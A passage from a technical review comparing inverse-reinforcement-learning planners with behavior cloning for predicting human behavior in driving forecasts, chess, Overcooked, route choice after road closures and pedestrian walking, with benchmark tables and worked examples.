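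Planning has a larger role in *GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025). A neural network assigns a reward to each cell of a 25 × 25 grid around the car, and the soft Bellman equations turn these rewards into a policy for moving between cells. This first stage is maximum entropy IRL with a proper likelihood over sequences of cells. The model then samples 600 rough plans from the policy, and a second network converts them into smooth paths. Finally, the model groups these paths into a few forecasts and adjusts them. The published scores are for the finished paths, so they also depend on the second network's supervised training.

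The same lead researchers used a similar reward grid in a second model, described by Pei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Foresight in Motion*. It adds a forecast of which cells other road users will occupy and a more elaborate network for producing the final paths. On the Argoverse test set, the two hybrids compare with four direct predictors, QCNet, SEPT, HPNet and GOHOME, as follows (lower is better throughout):

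| Model | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate | Brier score | brier-minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.734 | 1.067 | 0.106 | 0.626 | 1.693 |
| SEPT | 0.728 | 1.057 | 0.103 | 0.625 | 1.682 |
| HPNet | 0.748 | 1.086 | 0.108 | 0.591 | 1.677 |
| GOHOME | 0.943 | 1.450 | 0.105 | 0.533 | 1.983 |
| GoIRL | 0.783 | 1.126 | 0.110 | 0.568 | 1.695 |
| Foresight in Motion | 0.780 | 1.120 | 0.109 | 0.573 | 1.693 |

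In the standings reported in mid-2025, the best direct predictors were closer to the recorded paths than either hybrid. The hybrids had better Brier scores than QCNet, SEPT and HPNet, which Pei and colleagues present as a sign of more reliable confidence. But GOHOME, which uses no reward, had the best Brier score in the table, although its paths were much less accurate.

The hybrids did better on nuScenes, where forecasts cover six seconds. With five forecasts per case, GoIRL had an average error of 0.86 m and Foresight in Motion 0.88 m, compared with 0.96 m for UniTraj, the best direct model in their comparisons. nuScenes has only 32,000 training sequences, against Argoverse's 206,000, so this may be another case where planning helps when data are scarce. The networks around the reward also matter a great deal. P2T, an older reward-based predictor that represents the map as an image, had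 an error of 1.45 m, the worst in the comparison.

It would also be hard to infer what drivers want from these rewards, because the network produces a new reward grid for every scene, using the driver's recent motion as an input. Such a reward can encode almost any expected path, much as the log-policy reward can, whereas a fixed weight on comfort or speed has to fit many scenes at once.

### Removing the reward

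Only one of the two hybrid studies tested a version without the reward. Removing the reward branch from Foresight in Motion raised the final error on Argoverse's validation set from 1.01 m to 2.19 m, while replacing the reward module with an ordinary attention layer gave 1.49 m. However, the version without the branch is a poor substitute for a direct predictor. Its Brier score of 0.694 is what six equally likely forecasts would get, and LaneGCN, a direct predictor from 2020, has a final error of 1.36 m on the test set. The experiment shows that this network depends on its reward branch, but not that a network designed without one would do worse.

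Pei and colleagues also compared Foresight in Motion with QCNet and another leading direct model, DeMo, on three-second forecasts from the newer Argoverse 2 dataset. When all three models were trained with three seconds of future driving, the hybrid had a small lead. Its final error was 0.529 m, against 0.543 m for DeMo and 0.551 m for QCNet, and its Brier score was 0.617, against 0.626 and 0.629 (lower is better). Training the hybrid's reward on six seconds of future driving lowered its Brier score to 0.603, but that comparison is less fair because the direct models had no access to the extra three seconds.

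GoIRL reports tests that removed other components, but never the reward. The closest test removed the plan shares from the forecasts' probabilities, which normally combine a classifier's output with the share of sampled plans in each group. This worsened the Brier score from 0.623 to 0.631 and hardly changed the final error. Combining several models had a much larger effect, improving the Brier score from 0.623 to 0.568. GoIRL's advantage in confidence over QCNet and SEPT therefore comes more from combining models than from using plan shares in the probabilities.

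### Small errors on long drives

A cloned policy's errors can compound when it drives on its own in a simulator, but a forecast of three to eight seconds leaves little time for this. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. A policy that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations a human driver encounters may make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps of driving by itself.

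The bound grows with the square of the number of steps because an early mistake can spoil every later step. Suppose a policy errs once in 1,000 steps and can never recover. It will spend an average of 4.9 steps off course over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as many. If it always recovered at once, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. The bound is a worst case, and Ross and colleagues show that growth is linear when the human could recover from a mistake within a few steps and the policy's error rate stays as low in the situations its own actions create. Their method, DAgger, aims for linear growth by having the human label those situations, which is impossible with a fixed set of recordings.

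A good next-step likelihood doesn't rule out such failures. For example, a model could match human drivers perfectly except for a 1% chance, every half second, of swerving off the road. Its NLL would be only 0.01 nats per step worse than the best possible, but it would leave the road in 15% of eight-second forecasts and 99.8% of five-minute drives. The whole-drive likelihood would reveal the problem, because the loss adds up to 6 nats over five minutes.

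This idea underlies a later qualification of the quadratic bound. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyze cloning that minimizes log loss, which amounts to maximum likelihood over whole trajectories. They assume that the policy being copied always takes the same action in the same situation, and that the class of candidate policies contains it. With n recorded trajectories, the chance that the clone ever departs from the original during a run shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the same parameters apply at every step, this chance doesn't grow with the length of the run. A departure can lose at most the reward for the whole run, so the expected loss of reward grows only linearly with length.

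If total reward lies between 0 and R, and there are N candidate policies and n recorded trajectories, the expected reward lost is at most 8R log(2N/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.4% of R. The older bound still holds, because it assumes a fixed error rate per step. For a given number of recordings, a bad policy is easier to detect by its log loss when the recordings are longer, so the error rate per step falls.

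Human driving doesn't meet these conditions. Drivers act differently in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues prove that for such behavior the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of their length, even for methods that can ask the driver what to do. A model that lacks the driver's memory or goals also can't represent the driver's true policy. In Foster and colleagues' experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance didn't worsen with length, but the policies they copied came from reinforcement learning rather than from people.

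*GoIRL* argues that inferred rewards should reduce compounding errors, because a planner can find a route back from an unfamiliar position. Foster and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which the error of inverse reinforcement learning depends less on trajectory length than that of cloning, provided that the learner knows the environment's dynamics or can experiment in it. In practice, the advantage depends on whether the learned reward is still accurate in places human drivers rarely go. The benchmark results for *GoIRL* and *Foresight in Motion* can't show whether inferred rewards have this advantage, because each forecast covers at most six seconds and starts from the driver's true position.

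## Human play in chess, four-in-a-row and Overcooked

When a reward-based model predicts drivers badly, it is hard to tell whether the error comes from the inferred reward or the assumed planner. Games make this easier because their rules define the objective. A chess player wins, draws or loses, and two players in the cooking game Overcooked share 20 points for each soup they serve. A researcher can give this objective to a strong planner instead of inferring a reward from behavior. If the planner still predicts people badly, the error probably comes from the assumptions about how people plan or from the information the model has about their situation.

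One reply is that players also have private aims. They may avoid risky positions, save time or effort, or enjoy attacking. Their true reward would then differ from the official one, and this difference would again explain some of the reward-based model's prediction errors.

### Chess engines as predictors of human moves

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested how often the chess engines Stockfish and Leela choose the same move as a person. Stockfish searches through possible sequences of moves and scores the resulting positions with rules written by human experts. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with search. Both look for the move most likely to win.

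The researchers compared the engines with their own model, Maia, which has a network like Leela's but learned from human games. Maia predicts a person's next move without searching ahead, so it is a form of behavior cloning. Its input includes the last six moves by each player. The researchers trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from the website Lichess between players in one band of 100 rating points. A player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and the Lichess average is about 1500.

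Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of the moves made by players rated 1100 to 1999, depending on the version and the players' rating. Leela matched at most 46%. Maia matched between 46% and 53%, and each version of Maia did best on players rated close to those it was trained on.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, later tested the same models on a wider range of players, along with a successor that covers all ratings with one network:

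| Model | Rated up to 1600 | Rated 1600–2000 | Rated over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, best of three versions | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| Maia for 1100-rated players | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia for 1500-rated players | 50.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| Maia for 1900-rated players | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

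Maia-2's lead over the best engine shrinks from 11 percentage points among the weakest players to 5 among the strongest. We would expect this if everyone is trying to win and stronger players plan better.

These figures are weaker evidence against the engines than they seem, because many positions have several good moves, and an engine that picks only one will often miss the choice of a person who was planning equally well. The strongest versions of Leela and Stockfish pursue the same objective with superhuman skill, yet they agreed with each other on only 47% of positions, about as often as Leela matched 1900-rated players (46%). A fairer test would turn the engine's evaluations into probabilities and score those, as the route studies do, but neither study did this, so there is no likelihood gap between engines and clones to report.

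Ties between good moves don't fully explain Maia's lead over Leela. Every model was more accurate when one move was much better than the second best, but Maia's lead stayed about the same. Maia was also better at predicting bad moves, including blunders that cut the player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more. People's mistakes are therefore partly predictable, but a planner that only looks for the best move can't predict them.

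Limiting the planner's search depth doesn't fix its predictions either. If people were just planners who look a few moves ahead, a depth-limited Stockfish should predict their moves better than a full-strength one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the deepest version they tested was the best predictor for almost all ratings, although a version limited to depth 5 did worse than one limited to depth 1. Weakening an engine this way makes it lose more games, but it doesn't reproduce people's mistakes.

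### Adding planning to a cloned policy

Maia predicts moves without searching ahead, although chess players clearly do search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added search, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) raised accuracy with search by limiting how far it could move the prediction from that of the behavior-cloned model.

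Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, explores promising lines of play and evaluates them with Maia's own estimate of who will win. This gives each move a value Q(a), on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If τ is the cloned policy, the prediction π is approximately the policy that maximizes

Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(τ‖π)

The first term favors good moves, and the second penalizes departures from the clone, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Solving for π gives

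π(a) = λτ(a)/(α − Q(a))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the clone gives one move a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the search scores the second 0.1 higher, which equals five percentage points of winning chances if draws are impossible. With the largest penalty in the study (λ = 1.43), the second move's probability rises only to 42%. It rises to 49% with λ = 0.29 and to 70% with λ = 0.07.

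Jacob and colleagues applied this to three versions of Maia and to a clone of professional players of the board game Go. The figures with search are for the best penalty on each measure, and the NLL is per move:

| Players | Accuracy, clone | Accuracy, with search | NLL, clone | NLL, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | – | – |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 1.476 | 1.465 |
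| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 1.440 | 1.418 |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 1.388 | 1.359 |

Picking the best penalty after seeing the test results slightly overstates the search's benefit, but the three largest penalties all lowered the NLL for all three models scored this way. The gains per move are small, but over 40 moves by a 1900-rated player, a gain of 0.022 nats per move makes the sequence about 2.4 times as probable. With the smallest penalty, the search predicted moves worse than the clone did, raising the NLL for 1900-rated players to 1.529. This probably explains the earlier failure, since Jacob and colleagues note that it came from using a standard engine's settings.

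They suggest that the search helps because people plan, and plan more when they are skilled or have time. For 1900-rated players, the gain in accuracy grew from 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games to about 2 points in the slowest games, although the estimates for slow games are noisy. For 1500-rated players, it grew from 0.2 to 0.7 points.

Part of the gain from search may instead come from correcting a network that is too weak for the players it imitates, and a better network could achieve that part without search. Except in very fast games, the 1900 version of Maia plays clearly worse than the people it imitates, and adding search makes it much stronger. Search also improved each clone's accuracy more on players rated above those it had learned from. In Diplomacy without negotiation, a strategy game where seven players move at once, a similar method only equaled the clone's accuracy.

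### Better clones, memory and the clock

Improvements to the clones have since raised accuracy by more than search did. Maia-2 was about 2 percentage points more accurate on average than the best version of Maia. Tang and colleagues also report perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per move. It is roughly the number of equally likely moves that would leave a model as uncertain. For players rated 1600 to 2000, Maia-2 reduced perplexity from 4.71 to 3.90, a difference in NLL of 0.19 nats per move. For players rated up to 1600, the difference was only 0.03 nats.

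*Maia-2* takes only the current position and the two players' ratings as input. Tang and colleagues argue that a chess position contains all the information a player needs, and that earlier moves have little effect on people. A perfect player would need almost nothing beyond the position, the exception being rules about repeated positions. If earlier moves help predict a person's next move, either the person isn't choosing as a perfect player would, or the earlier moves contain information about the person that the model lacks.

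Earlier moves seem to help prediction. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that including them raised Maia's accuracy by about 3 percentage points. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer called Allie on whole games, treating moves like words in a text. On 884,049 test positions, Allie matched 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the version of Maia closest to the players' rating and 53.7% for GPT-3.5, a general language model given the game as text. Allie also has far more parameters and training games than Maia, so it is unclear how much of its lead over Maia comes from using earlier moves.

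Allie can also search, and it searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. With search, its playing strength came within 49 rating points of its opponents' on average. But the 55.7% figure comes from the network without search, so it is a result for a direct behavior model.

*Otter* (2026) reports a much larger effect of context. A model given only the position was 47.6% accurate, and one also given the history and time information was 55.2% accurate. But the position-only model's accuracy is 5.6 percentage points below the published accuracy of Maia-2, which doesn't use earlier moves either. The extra inputs may therefore have compensated for weaknesses that a better position-only model wouldn't have.

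The strongest evidence about clock information comes from a comparison with Maia-3, which *Chessformer* (2026) introduced as the successor to Maia-2. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves and uses it as the starting point for another search guided by a human policy. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), a model with clock information was 1.34 percentage points more accurate than Maia-3 across 1.49 million positions, and 4.92 points more accurate when the player was critically short of time. The second figure is exaggerated because Maia-3's training data left out such moments, but the model with clock information was also more accurate under Maia-3's own test conditions.

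The researchers then gave their model time information from the wrong positions, and 4.3 of the 4.9 points disappeared. This shows that the model relies on the clock, but the drop probably overstates how much the clock helps, because false information can do more harm than missing information.

Chess models also predict moves more accurately when they are adapted to the individual player. *Matilda* cites earlier work in which retraining Maia on one player's games improved accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games by that player. The method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) needs much less data because it starts from players with similar styles. Its best model was over 2.5 points more accurate than Maia and had a perplexity about 1.2 lower. Even a perfect model would fall far short of 100% accuracy, since the same player may choose a different move when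 a position recurs.

Most of these comparisons use accuracy. *UniMaia* (2026), which steers a chess model with written instructions, also reports the average probability the model gives to the human's move. This measure is closer to a likelihood than accuracy is but, like the Brier score, it barely penalizes extreme overconfidence.

### Whether private aims explain the engines' errors

Saving time is partly an official aim, because a player whose clock runs out usually loses. A quick and slightly worse move can therefore be the right choice. When it is, an engine that ignores the clock has the right objective but an incomplete description of the state. Time pressure can't explain most of the engines' errors, because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out games with a minute or less per player and all moves made with under 30 seconds left. A player may still move quickly out of boredom, which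 would be a private aim.

Caution is harder to measure. A cautious player might give up some chance of winning to make a draw more likely. That could explain a preference for quiet positions, but not leaving a queen where the opponent can take it for nothing. Players might also take more risks against weak opponents than strong ones. In tests of Maia-2, changing only the opponent's rating altered the predicted move in at most 6% of positions, while changing the player's own rating altered it in up to 22%. This suggests that adjusting caution to the opponent matters less than skill, but it doesn't rule out a constant dislike of risk, which would look the same against everyone.

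Player ratings are further evidence against private aims as the main cause of the prediction errors. Stockfish and Leela predict strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. If private aims caused most of the errors, strong players would need to have fewer such aims. Some strong players probably do care more about winning, but a simpler explanation is that they notice more of what the engine calculates.

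No result of this kind can refute the reply completely, because the log-policy reward can turn any pattern of moves into an aim. Jacob and colleagues' method shows how easily this happens. Their Diplomacy version uses the opposite KL divergence, KL(π‖τ), and the best policy is then

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) = exp(Q(a)/λ + log τ(a))

This is a soft planner with a bonus of log τ(a) for each move. The bonus can represent either the player's intuition about which moves deserve attention or a private preference for those moves, and the predictions are identical. To test the reply, a researcher has to specify the private aim in advance, for example by letting the value of a draw vary between players, and then check how much of the gap in held-out likelihood disappears.

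### A planner with human limits

Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, fitted a planning model to human play in a game like tic-tac-toe, where a player needs four pieces in a row on a 4 × 9 board. The model scores positions by a weighted sum of features, such as unfinished rows of two or three pieces, and explores the most promising continuation first. It drops continuations that score much lower than the best one, adds random noise to its evaluations and sometimes leaves out a feature.

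The researchers fitted the feature weights and these limits to each player's moves and cross-validated the model on held-out moves. In the fitted models, more experienced players searched deeper. The objective of getting four in a row stayed fixed, so the model could explain differences between players as differences in attention, noise and search depth.

Some private aims could still affect the fitted feature weights. If a player likes the center of the board for its own sake, the weight on central squares will rise, just as it would if the player overestimated how much the center helps to win. The model also allows only certain kinds of planner, and other researchers have used neural networks to find regularities that it misses.

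### A soft planner in Overcooked

In Overcooked, two players move around a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish. They share a score, which they earn only by serving soup. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) uses recorded games between people in three kitchen layouts (Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination). Unlike the chess engines, the study's planners give a probability to every action, so the study can compare them with a clone by cross-entropy, which here is the NLL per action.

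The standard planner in the study is Boltzmann rationality, which means soft planning for the known reward. In all three layouts, it predicted people no better than random guessing. With six possible actions, a uniform guess has a cross-entropy of log 6, or 1.79 nats. The behavior-cloning model was much better, and Laidlaw and Dragan's own model came close to it:

| Model | Prediction in the three layouts | Human games used before the test |
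|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | No better than random | None |
| Distribution over policies | Nearly as good as cloning | None |
| Behavior cloning | Slightly better than the distribution over policies | A separate set from the same layouts |

This is good evidence that a correct objective isn't enough, but the planner did "no better than random" partly because its temperature wasn't fitted to human play. A soft planner's choices become more random as its temperature rises, until it guesses uniformly, so with a temperature chosen to fit people, it could not have done worse than random. The researchers instead used the highest temperature at which the planner still earned a reasonable score; above that, it served almost no soup.

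In Overcooked, people make many apparent mistakes and still serve soup, partly because their mistakes are correlated. A player who walks the long way around a counter once will probably do so again, whereas a soft planner draws a new random action at every step.

### Predicting from a distribution over policies

Laidlaw and Dragan's model assumes that each person picks a whole policy and sticks to it. The probability of a policy is

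p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward and β is the inverse of the temperature. Better policies are more likely, and watching a player act gradually reveals which policy that player has. The formula also needs a weighting of policies before reward is considered. Laidlaw and Dragan chose one that favors consistent players, who nearly always do the same thing in the same place.

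Suppose two routes around a counter, left and right, are equally good. A soft planner gives each a 50% probability every time, whatever the player has done before. With Laidlaw and Dragan's weighting, if a player has gone left n times and never right, the probability of going left again is (n + 0.2)/(n + 0.4). This is 50% before the first trip, 86% after one and 95% after four. The model can therefore learn the kind of habit that the pooled logit missed in the earlier commuter example.

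The kitchen has too many states for an exact calculation over all policies, so the researchers trained a network that takes the state and a list of 1,000 random numbers. Each list produces a different policy, and training made these policies varied and good at earning reward. The researchers then sampled 50,000 policies, recorded one simulated game with each, and trained a transformer on those games to predict the next action from everything that came before. In the test, the transformer received a real player's moves and updated its predictions as the game went on.

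The final predictor is thus a sequence model trained on simulated games instead of human ones. It relied only on the rules, the reward and the earlier part of the current three-minute game. Human data played a small part in its design. Laidlaw and Dragan rejected a version with 100 random numbers because it was not flexible enough to capture human behavior, although the transformer turned out to predict equally well with either number.

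They say that the clone had far more data but don't give the number of games. For a sense of scale, a related Overcooked study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021), trained each clone in its new layouts on about 15 recorded games between two people. That is much more than one unfinished game, but far fewer than the millions used to train Maia.

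The clone was also a weak version of a direct behavior model. It saw only the current state, so it couldn't adapt to the player during the test, and the researchers stopped its training when it played the game best, not when it predicted people best. They also tested a network that learned from scratch during each game, but it generally did worse than both main models. A sequence model trained on human games, which they didn't test, would have been a stronger comparison. The near-tie therefore shows that a known reward and a memory can make up for a lack of human examples, but it doesn't show that a reward-based model would match the best direct model.

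### What players were doing most of the time

Most of the recorded actions in Overcooked are "stay", meaning the player did nothing. A three-minute game has about 1,200 steps, or one every 0.15 seconds, and people can't think and press keys that fast. For this reason, Knott and colleagues included a probability of pausing in their model of human players, and its fitted value averaged 0.6.

A model can get a respectable score just by matching how often players pause. If players stay 60% of the time, a model that assigns 60% probability to "stay" and splits the rest evenly among the other five actions has a cross-entropy of 1.32 nats. That is well below the 1.79 for uniform guessing, although the model contains no information about cooking. Laidlaw and Dragan found this problem in their own results. They tested a version of their model without the reward, which started from random policies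 and adapted to each player. It seemed to predict about as well as the clone and the full model, largely because it kept predicting "stay".

They then removed all "stay" actions from the data and from the models' predictions. The version without a reward did badly, which shows that knowing the objective helps predict what players do when they act. Boltzmann rationality improved, but the clone and the distribution over policies were still better. The distribution over policies had about the same cross-entropy as the clone and slightly lower accuracy.

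Much of the soft planner's failure on the full data therefore comes from leaving out how slowly people react. Adding a penalty for every key press to the reward would treat the pauses as a private aim. This might predict the number of pauses fairly well, but a player who is still deciding what to do, or whose fingers are slower than the game, isn't pursuing an aim by standing still. Effort also doesn't easily explain the consistent detours that remain, since a longer walk takes more key presses.

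Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if Boltzmann rationality fails to explain the behavior of people whose reward is known, researchers can't use it to recover an unknown reward from behavior. This goes too far as a general rule, because researchers can still use a planner with the wrong kind of noise to infer whether a player is heading for the onions or the dishes. But the warning is sound in practice, since a flexible reward fitted to these games using Boltzmann rationality would probably have included a bonus for standing still.

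### Cloned players in unfamiliar kitchens

Cloning predicted ordinary games well, but Knott and colleagues found that clones often behave badly in situations that are rare in the data. They placed players in hand-designed tests where the right action is obvious to a person. In one, a finished soup is on a counter and someone needs to deliver it. In another, the player holds an object that is useless at that moment.

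The best clones passed 21% of the tests that involved unusual kitchen states, while a planning-based model passed 81%. The planner lists the tasks to be done, chooses one and works out how to walk there. Its settings for how far it looks ahead and how often it pauses were fitted to human games. In ordinary play with a range of simulated partners, the clones averaged 71.8 and the planner 77.7, so average scores in familiar conditions barely reflected the gap.

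The clones had to learn what to do with a soup on a counter from a few recorded games, which may never have included that state. The planner could handle the soup without an example because its designers had written it a list of tasks with the objective in mind. The designers had also used a version of the planner, set to play as well as possible, to check that the tests were reasonable, which may have biased the tests in the planner's favor.

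These tests measure how sensibly a model plays, not how well it predicts people. A real player might not notice the soup for several seconds, so a model that delivered it at once would pass the test but predict that player poorly. Still, most people would eventually pick up the soup, and a clone that leaves it on the counter would predict them badly from then on.

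## What happens when the surroundings or the other agents change

The designers already knew the objective for the planner that did well in unfamiliar Overcooked kitchens. A researcher who infers a reward from recorded behavior can't be as sure of having the right one. A model that uses the inferred reward can replan when a road closes or traffic changes, but its forecast will be good only if that reward still applies.

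### What has to stay the same

A reward transfers only if people still want what they wanted before, the reward's features still represent those things, and people still plan the way the model assumes.

People's preferences can change even when the roads stay the same. Someone who takes the coast road on Sundays for the view may care only about travel time on Monday morning, and a reward function fitted to the Sunday trips will predict the commute badly.

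Features cause subtler failures, because a fitted weight often stands in for something the model leaves out. Tran and colleagues give the example of an inferred preference for staying at home, which may reflect childcare or a lack of usable transport. If a nursery opens nearby, the parent may start going out more, but a model with a fixed preference for staying at home will predict no change. Weights tied to particular places are also fragile. In Nottingham, Google's sparse reward included a large bonus for a road behind a gate that was never closed. If someone locked the gate and nobody updated the map, the model would keep predicting routes through it. A new road would have no such weight, so the model would have to rely on general features such as road type and speed.

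The third condition can fail without any sign in the original data. In the earlier commuter example, 70% of drivers took a 10-minute route over a 12-minute one, which gave a fitted penalty of 0.42 per minute. Suppose the researcher applies this penalty to a larger city, where the two routes take 20 and 24 minutes. The difference in minutes doubles, so the log odds double too, and the model predicts that 84% of drivers will take the faster route. But if drivers respond to the ratio of the two times, which is the same in both cities, the share stays at 70%. Data from the first city can't distinguish between these two kinds of driver. Tran and colleagues note more generally that different explanations of the randomness in people's choices imply different forecasts after a change.

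### A closed road

On the toy map from the first section, drivers choose between a highway and a side street that leads to a higher-reward road and a lower-reward road. If the higher-reward road closes and the researcher plans again with the same reward, the predicted share on the side street falls from 58% to 27%. The forecast changes at the decision before the closed road because the value of the side street depends on the roads that follow it.

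A cloned policy has no such link between decisions. Unless its inputs include the closure, it keeps its old turn probabilities and predicts that 42% of all drivers will take the closed road. The researcher can set the probability of that exit to zero, much as the mask in the Porto networks rules out unconnected roads. This corrects the forecast at the junction but not at the start, where both exits are open and the policy still predicts that 58% of drivers will take the side street.

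How much this costs in likelihood depends on what the drivers know. The table assumes that they really are soft-optimal planners and that those who reach the junction continue on the dearer road. It gives each model's extra NLL per trip, in nats, compared with a model that has the true probabilities:

| Model | Predicted share on the side street | Drivers know of the closure in advance | Drivers find out at the junction |
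|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based model, planned again | 27% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Clone with the closed exit removed | 58% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Unchanged clone | 58% | 0.55 | 0.76 |

If drivers learn of the closure only when they see the barrier, they choose at the start as they always did, and the clone with the closed exit removed is exactly right. The reward-based model could match it by planning on the old map until the junction. But the researcher would have to know that drivers were still relying on the old map, and couldn't learn this from trips recorded before the closure. In a real city, the right forecast would probably shift from the last column toward the middle one over several days as more drivers heard about the closure.

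The clone in this example is also a weak baseline. Zhao and Liang's cloned network in Shanghai takes in features of the shortest path to the destination. If a researcher recomputed those features after a closure, the network's predictions would change even at junctions far from the closed road. A recurrent network that has only a learned embedding for each road has no input that could change like this. Even with such a clone, the researcher could plan again using the log-policy reward. As shown earlier, this works for closures if drivers are soft-optimal planners, but not when a road leads somewhere new.

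A reward-based model can also get a closure wrong if the researcher represents it as a penalty. For example, if the researcher leaves the cheaper road on the map and lowers its reward by 3, the model predicts that 3.5% of drivers will use a road that nobody can enter. Tran and colleagues recommend putting known closures, one-way rules and opening hours into the set of available actions, because an impossible action still has some probability under any finite penalty. They also point out that drivers who never use a closed road haven't revealed a dislike of it.

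Other drivers also respond to the closure. The 27% forecast assumes that the highway is as fast as before, even though the model predicts many more cars on it. If the extra traffic eventually lowers the highway's reward from −3 to −3.5, the side street's share will settle at 38%. To forecast this, the researcher needs to model how traffic affects travel times and solve for routes and travel times together. Tran and colleagues say that predictions for a single traveler under fixed traffic conditions can't support claims about the effects of a policy. This limitation applies to both a clone and a planner with a perfect reward.

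### Pedestrians in a new scene

Pedestrians can take more paths than drivers, and the obstacles around them move more often. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) model pedestrians as walking efficiently toward a destination, and learn a cost for each feature of the surroundings from recorded walks. They argue that these costs, unlike costs attached to specific places, still apply after a place physically changes, and even in an entirely different place.

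Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, tested this idea with 92 videos from two outdoor scenes. In each video, a person walked up to a car, walked away from one, or crossed the scene. An image-recognition program labeled nine kinds of surface and object, including grass, sidewalk, fence and car. The reward was a weighted sum of features based on those labels, such as the distance to the nearest building. The model used maximum entropy planning on a grid laid over the ground.

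The researchers compared it with two direct behavior models. One predicts the next step from the features of the neighboring cells, without considering anything farther away. The other is a table that counts which way people walked from each cell. All models were scored on held-out tracks:

| Model | NLL per step |
|---|---|
| Reward-based model | 1.594 |
| One-step feature model | 1.935 |
| Table of moves from each cell | 2.152 |
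| Random walk | 2.197 |

The random walk guesses uniformly among nine moves, so its loss is log 9. The table was only 0.045 nats better, because most cells had too few recorded walks to count. The reward-based model beat the one-step model by 0.34 nats, so it gave each recorded step about 1.4 times the probability on average. It led in all six combinations of scene and activity, by 0.26 to 0.48 nats.

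Part of this lead probably comes from knowing the destination. The researchers fixed the start and goal of each test track, and the planner works backwards from the goal. Neither direct model receives the goal as an input. In Porto, giving a recurrent network the destination lowered its NLL by about 4 nats per trip, so leaving it out could matter a great deal here. A direct model can use a destination without planning for a reward. For example, the neural predictor in *Goal Driven Long Term Trajectory Prediction* (2021) models how pedestrians choose a goal and how that goal affects the rest of their path. A network of this kind would have been a stronger baseline.

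To test transfer, Kitani and colleagues fitted the reward weights in one scene and used them in the other. They measured the average distance between the real path and paths sampled from the model, in pixels on a plan of the ground:

| Weights fitted in | Error in scene A | Error in scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| Scene B | 10.4 | 9.0 |

Using the weights from scene B in scene A made the error slightly larger. In scene B, the weights from A did better than B's own, which the researchers attribute to having more training tracks from A. The weights transferred less well when the task was to reconstruct a person's path from the noisy output of a tracking program. On that task, the error in scene A was 4.9 pixels with the weights from B, compared with 3.3 with A's own.

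These results show that a preference for sidewalks over parking lots can carry over between two scenes from the same video collection, with the same activities and labels, but not that the reward-based model transfers better than a direct one. The table of moves is useless in a new scene, but the one-step model uses features that both scenes share, so the researchers could have transferred its weights in the same way. They didn't report a likelihood for the transferred models, so the 0.34-nat lead is evidence only about new walks in familiar scenes.

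### Habits of movement that don't depend on the place

Some direct regularities may survive a change of surroundings as well as any preference does. People tend to keep walking in roughly the direction they are already going, whatever building they are in. Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues (2009), in *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning*, added regularities of this kind to a planner. If E(a) is a weighted sum of features of the action and the recent past, and Q\*(a) is the cost of the cheapest route to the goal that begins with action a, the combined model is

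π(a) ∝ exp(−E(a) − Q\*(a))

Removing E leaves a planner much like the action-based model that earlier researchers used for taxi routes, while removing Q\* leaves behavior cloning by logistic regression. Because both sets of weights are fitted together, how much each part contributes depends on the data.

The researchers recorded people walking around an office with a laser tracker, fitted the model to 20 tracks and tested it on 20 others. Adding the angles between a person's recent movements substantially lowered the held-out NLL. They also returned to the 55,000 withheld turns by Pittsburgh taxi drivers and added two features to a planner with rich road features. One records whether the driver has already used a road on this trip, and the other whether the road leads to an intersection the driver has already passed. The NLL per decision fell from 0.294 to 0.226, below the 0.240 of the maximum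 entropy model without time and traffic features. Storing the last five decisions in the planner's state could also have represented memory, but it would have raised the number of states from about 316,000 to over 23 million.

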